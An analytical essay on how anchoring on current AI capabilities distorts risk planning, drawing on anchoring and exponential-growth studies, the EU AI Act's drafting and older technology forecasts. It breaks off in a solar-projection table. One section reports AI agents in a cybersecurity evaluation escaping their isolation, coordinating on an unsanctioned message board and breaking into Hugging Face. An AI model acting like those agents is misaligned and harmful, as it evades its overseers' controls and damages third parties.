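# Anchoring on current capabilities in AI risk planning

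## What it means to plan from today's AI systems

Plans for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on assumptions about what AI systems can do, and planners usually base those assumptions on current systems, which then change. When the AI company Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate more of it) were essentially chat interfaces. When it introduced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) noted that models could by then browse the web, write and run code, use computers and take many steps on their own. The company wrote that these new abilities had brought new risks and that it expected the pattern to continue.

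A plan's *capability baseline* is the statement of what AI systems can do that the plan starts from. For a plan written in September 2023, the baseline would have been a model that talks. A *capability shift* is a change in the level or kind of what AI systems can do that makes the baseline wrong, such as the move from models that talk to models that act. *Anchoring* means starting a judgment from a salient value or example, such as the best model of the day, and adjusting too little from it.

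Anchoring can lead to either under-preparation or over-preparation. *Under-preparation* is too little protection against a risk that a capability shift made real. *Over-preparation* is more cost or restriction than a risk warranted. Both are judged by what planners could have known. A safeguard against a danger that never arrives may therefore still have been sensible, like insurance on a house that doesn't burn down, and planners didn't under-prepare for a development if no available evidence pointed to it.

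### Anchoring in the laboratory

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

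The wheel result is striking because the subjects had watched the number come up, and it was worthless as evidence. The wheel is a poor match for planning for the same reason, since a planner starts from real information that they have found. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and gave a median answer of 512; the other saw the same numbers in descending order and gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. On Tversky and Kahneman's reading, the students made their own anchor from the first few multiplications and then adjusted upward far too little.

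Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied anchors that people supply themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, know that this is too high, and adjust downwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their reasoning mentioned adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) found that such adjustments tend to fall short, and *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) explained that people stop once they reach a value that seems plausible. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so a person who approaches from one side stops at the near edge of that range.

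A planner is much like the person guessing about vodka. Planners know that next year's AI models will differ from this year's, so they start from current capabilities and adjust upwards until the estimate seems reasonable. If a wide range of estimates would seem reasonable, they stop near the bottom of it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people avoid estimates that feel extreme, which keeps them even closer to their starting point. To someone used to the chatbots of 2023, an accurate description of the models of 2026 might well have felt extreme.

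The anchoring effect has held up better than the explanation that people stop adjusting too early. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people also adjust away from anchors that somebody else provides, and that the adjustment is hard to detect when people are unsure which direction to adjust in. If people simply stopped too early, more time should help. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 898 people that found no effect of time. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of either twice or half the true figure. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after the high hints, and a time limit of roughly two minutes did not significantly change that difference, though the group with the limit did not report feeling more hurried. In two studies that replaced open numerical answers with a visual scale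 or a choice between two options, the anchoring effect disappeared.

Warning people about anchoring has worked no better. FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2006 work, one failed and one mixed. The mixed one, by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), found robust anchoring, and forewarning did not change the size of the effect. The preregistered *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that incentives had little or no effect, although its debiasing measures did reduce anchoring. Telling planners to beware of anchoring, or giving them another month, is therefore probably a weak remedy.

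None of these people were writing AI policy, so applying results about river lengths to risk plans is an inference. The metastudy found that people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less, so specialists should be less susceptible. But it also found that less informative anchors had less influence, and the performance of today's best model is very informative about the next one, so it could be a strong anchor. Planners have good reason to stay fairly close to current performance, but it is hard to know how close.

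Tversky and Kahneman traced two more planning errors to anchoring. People who give a range for an unknown quantity tend to start from their best guess and widen it too little. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges meant to contain them 98% of the time. People also overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen, because they anchor on the chance of each one. Most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red to a bet at even odds, although the chance of seven reds is only 48%. If a plan for responding to a dangerous model depends on seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, it will likewise fail slightly more often than it works.

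### Misjudged growth

Anchoring concerns the starting point, but planners can also misjudge the rate of change. People systematically underestimate exponential growth, which Wagenaar and Sagaria studied in 1975 with an index that reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before. When people extend the series to 1980, they guess far below the correct value, which the follow-up *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives as 22,026.

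According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), people don't seem to treat the series as a straight line. Their answers fitted a simple model in which they apply a constant growth factor that is too small, and showing them more of the series does not help. If the true factor per step is *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, people behave as though it were *αe*<sup>*βb*</sup>, with *α* at or slightly above 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. In the series above, *b* is 1. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, a yearly factor of 2.72 becomes 1.22, and five years of growth from 148 gives about 400 instead of the correct 22,026.

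The 1975 study is weak evidence by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and complains that researchers cite it more and more. However, later studies with other designs find the same bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) used the set-up of *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They asked people to imagine a country with 974 infections and to estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. For growth of 26% a day, the median guess was 15,000, while the correct answer is 999,253. Other participants were told that infections double every three days, which is almost the same rate. Their median guess was 256,000, still far too low but 17 times higher than that of people given the percentage.

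People underestimate exponential growth even while living through it. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate case numbers for five days in March 2020 that had just passed. The estimates rose in roughly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found marked underestimation during the pandemic. The underestimation was worst when people read the figures from a linear graph, and their predictions were more accurate with a logarithmic scale.

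How much of this applies to AI depends on which measures of AI progress grow exponentially, and for how long. When a measure does, a planner who reads that it goes up 26% per period will picture a much smaller change than one who reads that it doubles every three periods. But Schonger and Sele point out that real growth often runs into limits, so a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, may describe the long run better. A planner who has learned to distrust straight lines and extends an exponential for ten years is anchoring on the exponential instead, and will probably over-prepare.

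### Level, kind and use

The phrase "assuming AI stays the same" combines three assumptions. A plan can assume that the level of capability, the kind of system, or the way people use it will not change, and each assumption can fail separately.

Most obviously, a plan can assume that AI systems will stay at their current level of capability. For a while, an AI company could test a model on biology and, if it did badly, conclude that it would be little help to someone making a weapon. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue strongly from them that the risk is low, though it adds that passing is not strong evidence of high risk. Planners who still relied on the old scores would prepare too little. They can also prepare too much if they assume that a current weakness will last. Suppose a health regulator requires two doctors to check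 every summary an AI system writes, because present systems often invent details. If later systems make fewer such errors than doctors do, and the regulator had good reason to expect this but set no date for review, patients will keep paying for a check they no longer need.

A mistake about the kind of system is harder to anticipate, because it may not show up in test scores. Planners who think of a language model as something that answers questions will worry about dangerous answers and pay for text filters. Those filters may do little about a model that deletes a company's files without producing an objectionable sentence. A mistake of this kind can also cause over-preparation and under-preparation at once. Suppose a law puts a heavy burden on every system with a certain internal design because the most capable models of the day share it. If developers then move to a different design, the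 law will keep burdening the harmless older systems and miss the new ones.

The way people use AI can change even if the technology doesn't. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argued in a 2024 post in his newsletter *One Useful Thing* that AI would bring years of disruption even with no further technical advance, because organisations had barely begun to fit existing systems into their work. A plan based on early, casual use will be inadequate once the same model is built into payroll, hiring and customer record systems. Mollick also notes that the AI assistants in office software are often much more limited than the best models. If most use moves into such products, safeguards designed for an open public chatbot may be more burdensome than the remaining risk justifies.

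Planners can anchor on the same AI system in opposite directions, depending on which example they have in mind. AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged" in Mollick's word. Systems do well at some tasks that people find hard and terribly at others that people find easy. A planner who has just watched a model fail at something trivial may anchor low, while one who has just watched it build a working game may anchor high. Tversky and Kahneman described a related effect in planning an expedition. If the planners can vividly picture many difficulties, the expedition looks exceedingly dangerous, though the ease of picturing a disaster is a poor guide to its likelihood. If some dangers are hard to conceive of, the planners underestimate the risk.

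### Why institutions plan from the present

Even a planner without these biases would tend to plan from present systems, because only existing systems can be tested. Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then commitments, promises to adopt a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. The company defined its earlier safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Evidence about present systems also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, and says that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

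Officials also have to justify costs to the people who bear them. This is easier after a harm has happened, when they can point to victims, records and perhaps a court judgment. For a harm expected from the next generation of models, they have only an argument. An official who acts on that argument and turns out to be wrong has visibly wasted money, while one who waits can say that the evidence was not yet there. Anthropic had a similar problem when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It applied the safeguards to its own products anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Anthropic has an interest in this account, since it was explaining a change to its own commitments, but the problem is a general one.

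Mollick found that very few of the organisations he talked to seriously allowed for continued improvement in AI, even though many plan a decade or more ahead. This is one observer's impression from conversations in 2024, not a survey. He attributes it partly to public discussion of AI's future, which dwells on superintelligence. That seems to leave nothing to plan for, and people who must choose between planning for superintelligence and planning for nothing choose nothing. He also found that most people he spoke to had used only older models such as GPT-3.5, when much better ones were available, so their planning started from an outdated baseline.

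These causes need different remedies from the psychological ones. An official may forecast rapid progress accurately and still write a plan for today's systems because that is the plan a legislature will accept, so better forecasting training would not change the plan.

### Why a plan still needs a baseline

Planners should still take present systems into account. In the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe the mental shortcuts they studied as "highly economical and usually effective". A planner who ignores what current models can do will replace that evidence with another anchor, perhaps a company's forecast or a film, which will usually be worse.

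Present systems also pose risks. Mollick's examples from 2024 were targeted phishing on a mass scale and changes to how students learn, and a plan has to deal with problems like these whatever comes next. A specific description of current systems also helps planners see what a capability shift changes. Planners who wrote down in 2023 that "models produce text and take no actions," rather than only that "AI is advancing rapidly," could tell, on the day a model first ran its own code, which parts of their plan were no longer true.

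## How to tell whether a plan failed because of anchoring

When a plan for AI risk fails, its authors may have anchored on the systems of their day. But they may also have had no evidence that those systems were about to change, or they may have foreseen the change and lost an argument about money. Better forecasting would help in only some of these cases, so a reviewer needs a way to separate them. Four questions do most of the work:

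1. What capability did the plan assume?
2. Was contrary evidence available when the planners wrote it?
3. Did the planners see that evidence and adjust too little, or did politics, cost or law decide the matter?
4. Would a different assumption have changed the plan?

Planners rarely write down what AI capabilities they assumed, so a reviewer often has to infer them from what the plan regulates, tests or funds. Evidence against those assumptions counts only if it predates the plan. If there was no such evidence, the planners were surprised and shouldn't be blamed for anchoring. If there was evidence but they never came across it, their monitoring was poor. The plan failed because of anchoring if they knew that AI was changing and allowed for some change, but too little.

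Minutes, successive drafts and replies to consultations help to show whether a plan failed because of anchoring or politics. Planners who anchored will have treated the new evidence as minor, while those who lost a political dispute will have treated it as important before giving way, and will usually have left some record of who wanted what.

Reviewers who ask whether a different assumption would have changed the plan are less likely to blame a mistake that did no harm. For example, a duty to report serious accidents works about equally well whether the AI system writes text or operates a computer, so planners who guessed wrong about which it would be have lost little. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a plan that proved too strict. In that case, the contrary evidence would be signs that a danger was receding or that a weakness of current systems would soon disappear.

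### Hindsight, and precautions that nobody needed

Anyone who asks these questions already knows how things turned out, and that distorts the answers. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that one of these outcomes had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't told an outcome.

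A reviewer can reduce the bias by using only documents from before the event and by including warnings that did not come true. A warning that came true looks much less impressive among thirty others that seemed equally urgent at the time than it does on its own.

Hindsight misleads people about precautions too. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid will do €1 billion of damage next year. A safeguard that costs €10 million would halve the damage. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × €1 billion, or €25 million, so the officials should buy the safeguard. Yet there is a 95% chance that no such attack will happen and the money will look wasted.

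The quiet year is also very weak evidence that the officials' estimate of 5% was too high. Suppose a critic had put the chance of an attack at 1%. A quiet year was 99% likely under the critic's estimate and 95% likely under the officials', so it favours the critic's estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. An attack would have favoured the officials' estimate by a factor of five. If the chances stayed the same from year to year, it would take about 39 quiet years in a row to favour the critic's estimate as strongly as one attack would favour the officials'.

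This defence is open to abuse, since people can say that almost any precaution might have been needed. It works best for officials who wrote down their probability and costs beforehand, so that others can check whether the estimate was reasonable given what the officials knew. Similarly, planners who skip a cheap safeguard and then have a quiet year were lucky, which doesn't show that they were right.

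### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the four questions because its drafting is well documented and informed people disagree about what went wrong. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the elected Parliament then each adopt a position, and the three institutions negotiate the final text.

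The common account is that ChatGPT took EU lawmakers by surprise. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* says that the April 2021 proposal might have suited the technology of its time but did not anticipate ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) likewise says that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* adds that the timing was lucky, because ChatGPT came out while Parliament was still deliberating and there was time to fill a "significant hole" in the draft.

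In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) calls this story incomplete. He argues that critics had pointed out the gap in August 2021 and that legislators adapted the law as the technology changed. Uuk has a stake in the argument because he heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that gave one of those early warnings, and helped to shape the provisions he defends.

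### What the Commission assumed

The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants would carry strict obligations and a spam filter would not. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain that this approach comes from EU product safety law, in which the same product can face different rules depending on what its maker sells it for. Synthetic fabric for reinforcing the ground, for example, must meet one standard if it is sold for roads and another if it is sold for dams. Under the AI proposal, testing likewise did not have to go beyond what a system's intended purpose required. That makes sense for a program that sorts CVs, but it leaves testers with no particular purpose to test when a language model can draft contracts, write code or discuss symptoms.

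Boine and Rolnick also trace where this picture of AI came from. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals. By 2021 its definition began with the word "software" and no longer mentioned autonomy. In between, public debate turned to statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict from about half a dozen variables whether defendants would reoffend. Bias in such predictions was one of the few concrete examples of harm in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which laid out the approach the proposal later followed.

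The Commission fairly clearly assumed that an AI system would have a purpose chosen by its maker and would mostly give people scores and recommendations. This assumption was more about the kind of system than its level of ability.

The European Commission did try to allow for change. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* called the proposal's basic choices "future-proof" and promised mechanisms for adapting the rules as technology evolved. The proposal also limited legal intervention to situations where there was already cause for concern or where the Commission could reasonably anticipate it in the near future. The main mechanism let the Commission add new entries to the list of high-risk systems. But as Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, a group of academics mostly at Cambridge, pointed out in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), new entries had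 to fall within the eight areas already on the list. A personal assistant that gave people financial, legal or medical advice did not appear to fit into any of them.

### What people knew, and when

GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time and one with no single intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick cite it as evidence that the proposal was already out of date when the Commission published it. Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) report in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that the 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once, and that its references to AI-generated content were mostly about deepfakes, which are faked images or recordings of real people.

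More explicit warnings came in August 2021, when the Commission consulted the public. Clarke and colleagues named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, as examples of increasingly general systems. They described a likely loophole in which one company builds a general language model, another adapts it for use in a hospital or a law court, and the proposal does not make clear which of them must meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with such systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) came out the same month. According to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, it described how GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence and asked for a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses.

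Contrary evidence was available, but not all of it existed when the proposal was written. The August warnings came four months later, so they can be used to judge the Council and Parliament but not the officials who wrote the first draft. For those officials, the relevant evidence is GPT-3, which was enough to show that AI systems without a fixed purpose existed. It would be hindsight bias to expect the Commission to have foreseen from GPT-3 that one such system would have an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

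The warnings also stood out less in 2021 than they do now. Regulating general-purpose systems was one of nine recommendations in the summary by Clarke and colleagues, listed alongside a concern that companies would play down the role of AI in their decisions. An official who read the whole submission carefully could have chosen a different priority.

### Why the warnings changed so little at first

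The Council took up the problem within months, in a November 2021 progress report by Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). Slovenia noted that companies might build general-purpose AI into other systems while its original developer had little influence over whether the result complied with the law. It proposed that whoever gave such a system a specific purpose be treated as the provider, who bears most of the obligations.

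Uuk correctly describes this as the first suggestion that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but the proposed treatment was an exemption. Under the draft text, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), putting a general-purpose system on the market should not "as such" trigger any of the law's requirements. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read it the same way. If the Slovenian officials had anchored on narrow AI systems, they would probably have extended the rules a little and stopped. Instead, they correctly identified the new kind of system and exempted its developers from the rules. Their progress report doesn't give cost as the reason, though it records member states' worries that the law as a whole would burden businesses, especially small ones.

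After France took over the presidency, its May 2022 draft deleted the exemption and placed some obligations on developers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk uses (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). The same month, the Future of Life Institute argued that such systems could spread into new areas much faster than the EU could pass new laws (excerpted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI*, 2022).

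Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of such systems defied the logic of the Act and departed from the Commission's draft, which had left them out. This argument makes the first draft the default, so any departure from it has to be justified. Once an institution has published a plan, people who benefit from its original assumption can defend that assumption even when nobody believes it any more.

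The Council of the EU saw the problem of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, but postponed most of the answer. Member states' ambassadors dealt with the text of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, according to the Council's *Summary Record* (2022), and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that they had agreed on general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December. They accepted that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left it to a later legal act to specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment, according to the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

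In April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, signed its *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022). The report proposed classifying AI-written text that could pass for human writing as high-risk, a change that Rosenauer listed among the main points in *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*. In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth and was a discussion for another time. Without the earlier proposal as context, his remark sounds as if he hadn't noticed what was happening.

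OpenAI objected in a white paper for EU officials that this wording could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E high-risk by default. The company said in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* that it sent the paper in September 2022 at policymakers' request. Parliament's negotiators therefore knew about systems that write convincing text, and had drafted a rule for them, months before ChatGPT. Tudorache's remark seems to reflect a decision about what belonged in this law. But he may have underestimated how much such systems would soon matter, since he said in the same interview that he feared Big Brother more than the Terminator.

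It is harder to judge how much of the delay came from lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) credits the technology companies with persuading both Parliament and the Council to postpone the question. But the Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the companies' request for a delay doesn't prove that they caused it. Member states also had their own reasons to keep the law light.

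Politics, cost and legal structure explain the Council's outcome better than anchoring does, and the same is probably true of Parliament in early 2023. The Commission's first draft is the best candidate for anchoring, because officials kept their February 2020 approach in April 2021 although GPT-3 had appeared in between. But Boine and Rolnick attribute the continuity to path dependence, the way earlier legal choices constrain later ones. Officials who were building on product safety law would have based the draft on intended purposes whatever they thought of GPT-3. Both explanations predict the same text, but internal drafts could distinguish them if the drafts show whether officials discussed general-purpose models and, if so, whether they dismissed the models as unimportant or found no legal place for them.

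### Whether a different assumption would have changed the law

Starting from GPT-3 would probably have changed part of the first draft, because officials would have had to decide who is responsible when one company adapts another's model, as Clarke and colleagues asked them to. The Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies all tried to settle this once they recognised the problem.

But Slovenia and France both understood what general-purpose systems were and still wrote opposite rules six months apart, so a correct picture of the technology did not determine the rules. The strongest rules came only after ChatGPT had made the subject popular. In April 2023 a small group of members of Parliament worked out new provisions in 11 days, including a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Tudorache told Coulter and Mukherjee that he was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.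 The position Parliament adopted in June required developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, to identify and reduce risks before release and to register their models in an EU database.

Even then the outcome was uncertain. In November 2023 France and Germany were among the member states opposing stricter rules for the most powerful models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. All developers of general-purpose models must meet basic requirements such as technical documentation, though the requirements are lighter for most open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used in training, must also test their models adversarially, report serious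 incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Even if the Commission had taken GPT-3 seriously in 2021, it would hardly have got all of these rules past the member states.

Uuk is therefore right that lawmakers knew of the gap long before ChatGPT, and "blindsided" describes only their surprise at how fast people adopted ChatGPT. The process did adapt, as he claims, but slowly. The public warnings came in August 2021, the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start in August 2026, five years after the warnings. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Berkman Klein Center's point about luck also partly holds. The Council's text suggests that if ChatGPT had come out after the law was final, general-purpose AI would still have faced some rules, but probably later and weaker ones.

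### An open case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

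The failed assumption seems to have been that the agents would stay isolated. California's claim that the attack was foreseeable amounts to saying that evidence against this assumption was available before July, and documents released in the lawsuit may settle whether it was. But a ruling for California wouldn't show that anyone had anchored, because foreseeability in law generally concerns what a reasonable company would have expected. A company could lose the same case whether its staff had pictured older, less capable agents or its managers had known the danger and wanted to save money.

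Hindsight bias is a particular danger here, because it is hard to know that 700 agents joined an attack and still see the evaluation as its planners saw it in June. The relevant evidence is in earlier test results, risk assessments and staff warnings, including warnings about other evaluations that went smoothly. If agents had got around their restrictions in earlier tests and staff had allowed for only slightly more of the same, that would suggest anchoring. A better forecast would not have prevented the break-in if staff had asked for stronger isolation and managers had refused because of cost or a deadline.

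## What earlier technology assessments got wrong, in both directions

Older cases are easier to judge than the Hugging Face break-in, because their outcomes are clear and most of the documents are public. An American list of coming inventions, an assessment of machine translation and a long series of solar projections were all wrong in some way. The strict rules for genetic engineering are harder to classify, because the danger they were meant to prevent never appeared.

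### The 1937 list of inventions

In July 1937 a committee advising President Franklin Roosevelt tried to work out which inventions would change American life. The National Resources Committee's *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937) ran to 388 pages. Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, and the sociologist William Fielding Ogburn directed the work. The committee picked out 13 inventions for planning boards to study immediately:

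- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- the car trailer
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft that could climb and land steeply
- "tray agriculture", or growing crops without soil

This is a respectable list. Television, plastics and air conditioning changed daily life, and the cotton picker transformed farm work in the American South. But all 13 inventions already existed in some form. The committee was good at spotting inventions that worked but hadn't yet spread.

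It did much worse with things that barely existed. Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, discussed the omissions in a public lecture. *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (Townes, 1993) says the experts were meant to look 25 years ahead and lists what they left out: antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, the computer and the laser. Townes also counted genetic engineering, which is unfair because biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, after that period. He was arguing that planners can't foresee scientific discoveries, so he had a reason to dwell on the misses.

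The committee could not have known about nuclear power, because chemists only discovered fission at the end of 1938. A few years earlier Ernest Rutherford, who knew the field as well as anyone, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Radar existed, but governments were keeping it secret. Engineers at Caltech were working on rockets but told their students not to talk about it, because science fiction had made the subject disreputable. The best candidates for a real oversight are penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had described in print eight years before the report, and the jet engine, which Frank Whittle had patented in 1930. Even those would have been hard to pick out from hundreds of other curiosities. Townes himself thought that few people at the time could have written a better report.

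It is hard to tell what harm the omissions did, because no major decision seems to have depended on the list. The committee correctly named synthetic rubber in 1937, but the United States still had almost no factories for it when Japan cut off most of the country's natural rubber in 1942, and had to build the industry during the war.

### ALPAC and machine translation

By the early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

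ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation strictly, as useful text that a computer produces without human editing. By that standard, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee had good evidence for seeing no immediate prospect of it. When a Georgetown University project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human editors, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a reading test on physics papers, people given unedited machine translations took 21% longer and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people given a human translation.

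Machine translation didn't save money either. The Air Force's machine-aided translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. Another government service supplied better translations for $16 per 1,000 English words.

The committee was careful about the future, writing that nobody could rule out a sudden success but that it thought one very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, agreed that the systems of the time were useless without editing. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though when was "anybody's guess". Both views have held up well. Free online translation took another three decades to reach the public, and today's language models routinely translate general scientific text.

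The assessment did have flaws. The committee printed recent output next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration and observed that the older sentences were more readable. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that the 1954 program could handle only a small, restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate ordinary scientific prose, and two of the four were still prototypes. He also thinks the government had spent closer to $12–13 million on American machine translation research than the $20 million ALPAC reported. But he accepts that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

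The assumption that aged worst was about demand for translation. ALPAC looked only at American officials and scientists who needed to read Russian. It found about 500 translators looking for work and concluded that there was no emergency. It wrote that its attitude might have been different had the need been pressing. Hutchins objects that this ignored commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. ALPAC also ignored price. The 500 idle translators show that supply met demand at $16 or more per 1,000 words, but they are little evidence of how much people would want translated if it cost almost nothing.

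ALPAC's recommendations also differed from what followed. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science, and to pay for practical aids to human translators. A trial in Mannheim had impressed it: translators with ordinary dictionaries took on average 66% longer than those with a glossary that a computer had compiled for the text. In July 1966 Pierce added a request for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics. According to the covering letter, people feared that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that field as well.

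Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that it was hopeless. He adds that people exaggerate the report's effect. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had already closed, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963, while work in Texas went on until 1975. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, described a field that had already lost its appeal when ALPAC's report came out. ALPAC probably hastened a decline that was already under way.

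Hutchins estimates that the United States lost two decades, during which Europe and Japan moved ahead. It's hard to know how much steady funding would have achieved on the computers of the 1970s. Still, ALPAC had found that machine translation didn't work yet and wouldn't soon, and many readers took this to mean that it never would.

### The solar projections

The solar power projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* were far too low for many years running. The agency (IEA) advises mostly wealthy countries, and governments and investors rely on the report. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency's description of it as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections".

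Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher on electric transport, made the problem famous with a chart comparing each year's solar projection with actual installations. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level.

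Updating the starting point does not fix this kind of error. Suppose installations grow by 30% a year and a forecaster always assumes they will stay flat. After five years, actual installations are about 3.7 times the forecast (1.3<sup>5</sup>). If the forecaster makes a new five-year forecast a year after the first, starting from an accurate baseline, it will also be too low by a factor of 3.7.

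Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. The table compares several projections with later figures, drawing partly on pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Solar capacity is in gigawatts (GW).

| Forecaster and year | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 GW in total by 2030 | The world passed this level in 2016 |
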